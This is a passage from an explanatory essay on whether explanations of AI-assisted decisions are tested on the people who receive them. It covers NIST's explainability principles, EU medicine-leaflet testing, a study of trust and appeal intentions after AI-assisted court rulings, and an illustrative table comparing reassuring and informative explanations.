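The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to asking whether people understand explanations. Its 2021 report on explainable AI sets out four principles, one of which is that explanations should be "meaningful", or understandable to their intended audience. A separate principle is that they should accurately reflect how the system produced its output. NIST also recognizes that different audiences may need different explanations. It would be hard to establish that an explanation was meaningful in this sense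 without showing it to its audience. But companies are not legally required to follow the principles.

None of these rules obliges anyone to test an explanation on its users before sending it out. Such a duty would be workable, since EU law on medicines already requires the leaflet in a package to reflect consultations with the patients it is meant for, to ensure that it is legible, clear and easy to use. Manufacturers usually meet this requirement by asking a small number of people to find and explain information in a draft. This tests comprehension but does not show that patients take their medicine more safely. A similar test of a refusal letter would still show whether readers thought that a balance of $14,000 guaranteed approval.

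### Who gains when people accept a decision

An organization that does test its explanations still has to choose what to measure, and its interests may differ from those of the people who receive the explanations. A study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, announced in November 2026 in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, shows how this can happen. In the study, 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavorable court decision that a judge or court had made with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third read no explanation.

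On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

The general description of the AI system produced most of the reduction in the intention to appeal, even though it gives a litigant little information about whether her own case went wrong. The researchers attribute the effect on trust mainly to people's feeling that the court respected them. It is reasonable to want respect from a court, and people who lose a case may be better off if they can accept a fair result, but they can feel respected whether or not the ruling was correct. The study had no group with a placebic explanation, so it can't show how much of the effect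 required real information.

These results do not show that explanations always make people more accepting. At the fashion company, employees followed more advice from the model they could not inspect. Participants in the court study were imagining a ruling, and someone facing a real loss of money or custody might appeal regardless of how the court explained it.

If the effect occurs in real courts, its value depends on which appeals disappear. The following made-up example has 100 unfavorable rulings, 20 of which are wrong.

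| What litigants receive | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 |
| Reassuring explanation | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 40 |
| Informative explanation | 24 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 40 |

The reassuring explanation lowers every litigant's chance of appealing by a fifth, so two more people accept a ruling they should have challenged. The informative explanation helps people tell whether they have a case, which prevents 16 pointless appeals and prompts six justified ones. An average score for trust or the intention to appeal cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

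The same applies to a bank that judges its letters by the number of complaints. Either kind of letter would save the same amount of staff time, and the reassuring kind is easier to write. To find out which kind it was sending, the bank would have to review a sample of refusals independently, including uncontested ones, and check whether the letters had led the right applicants to object.
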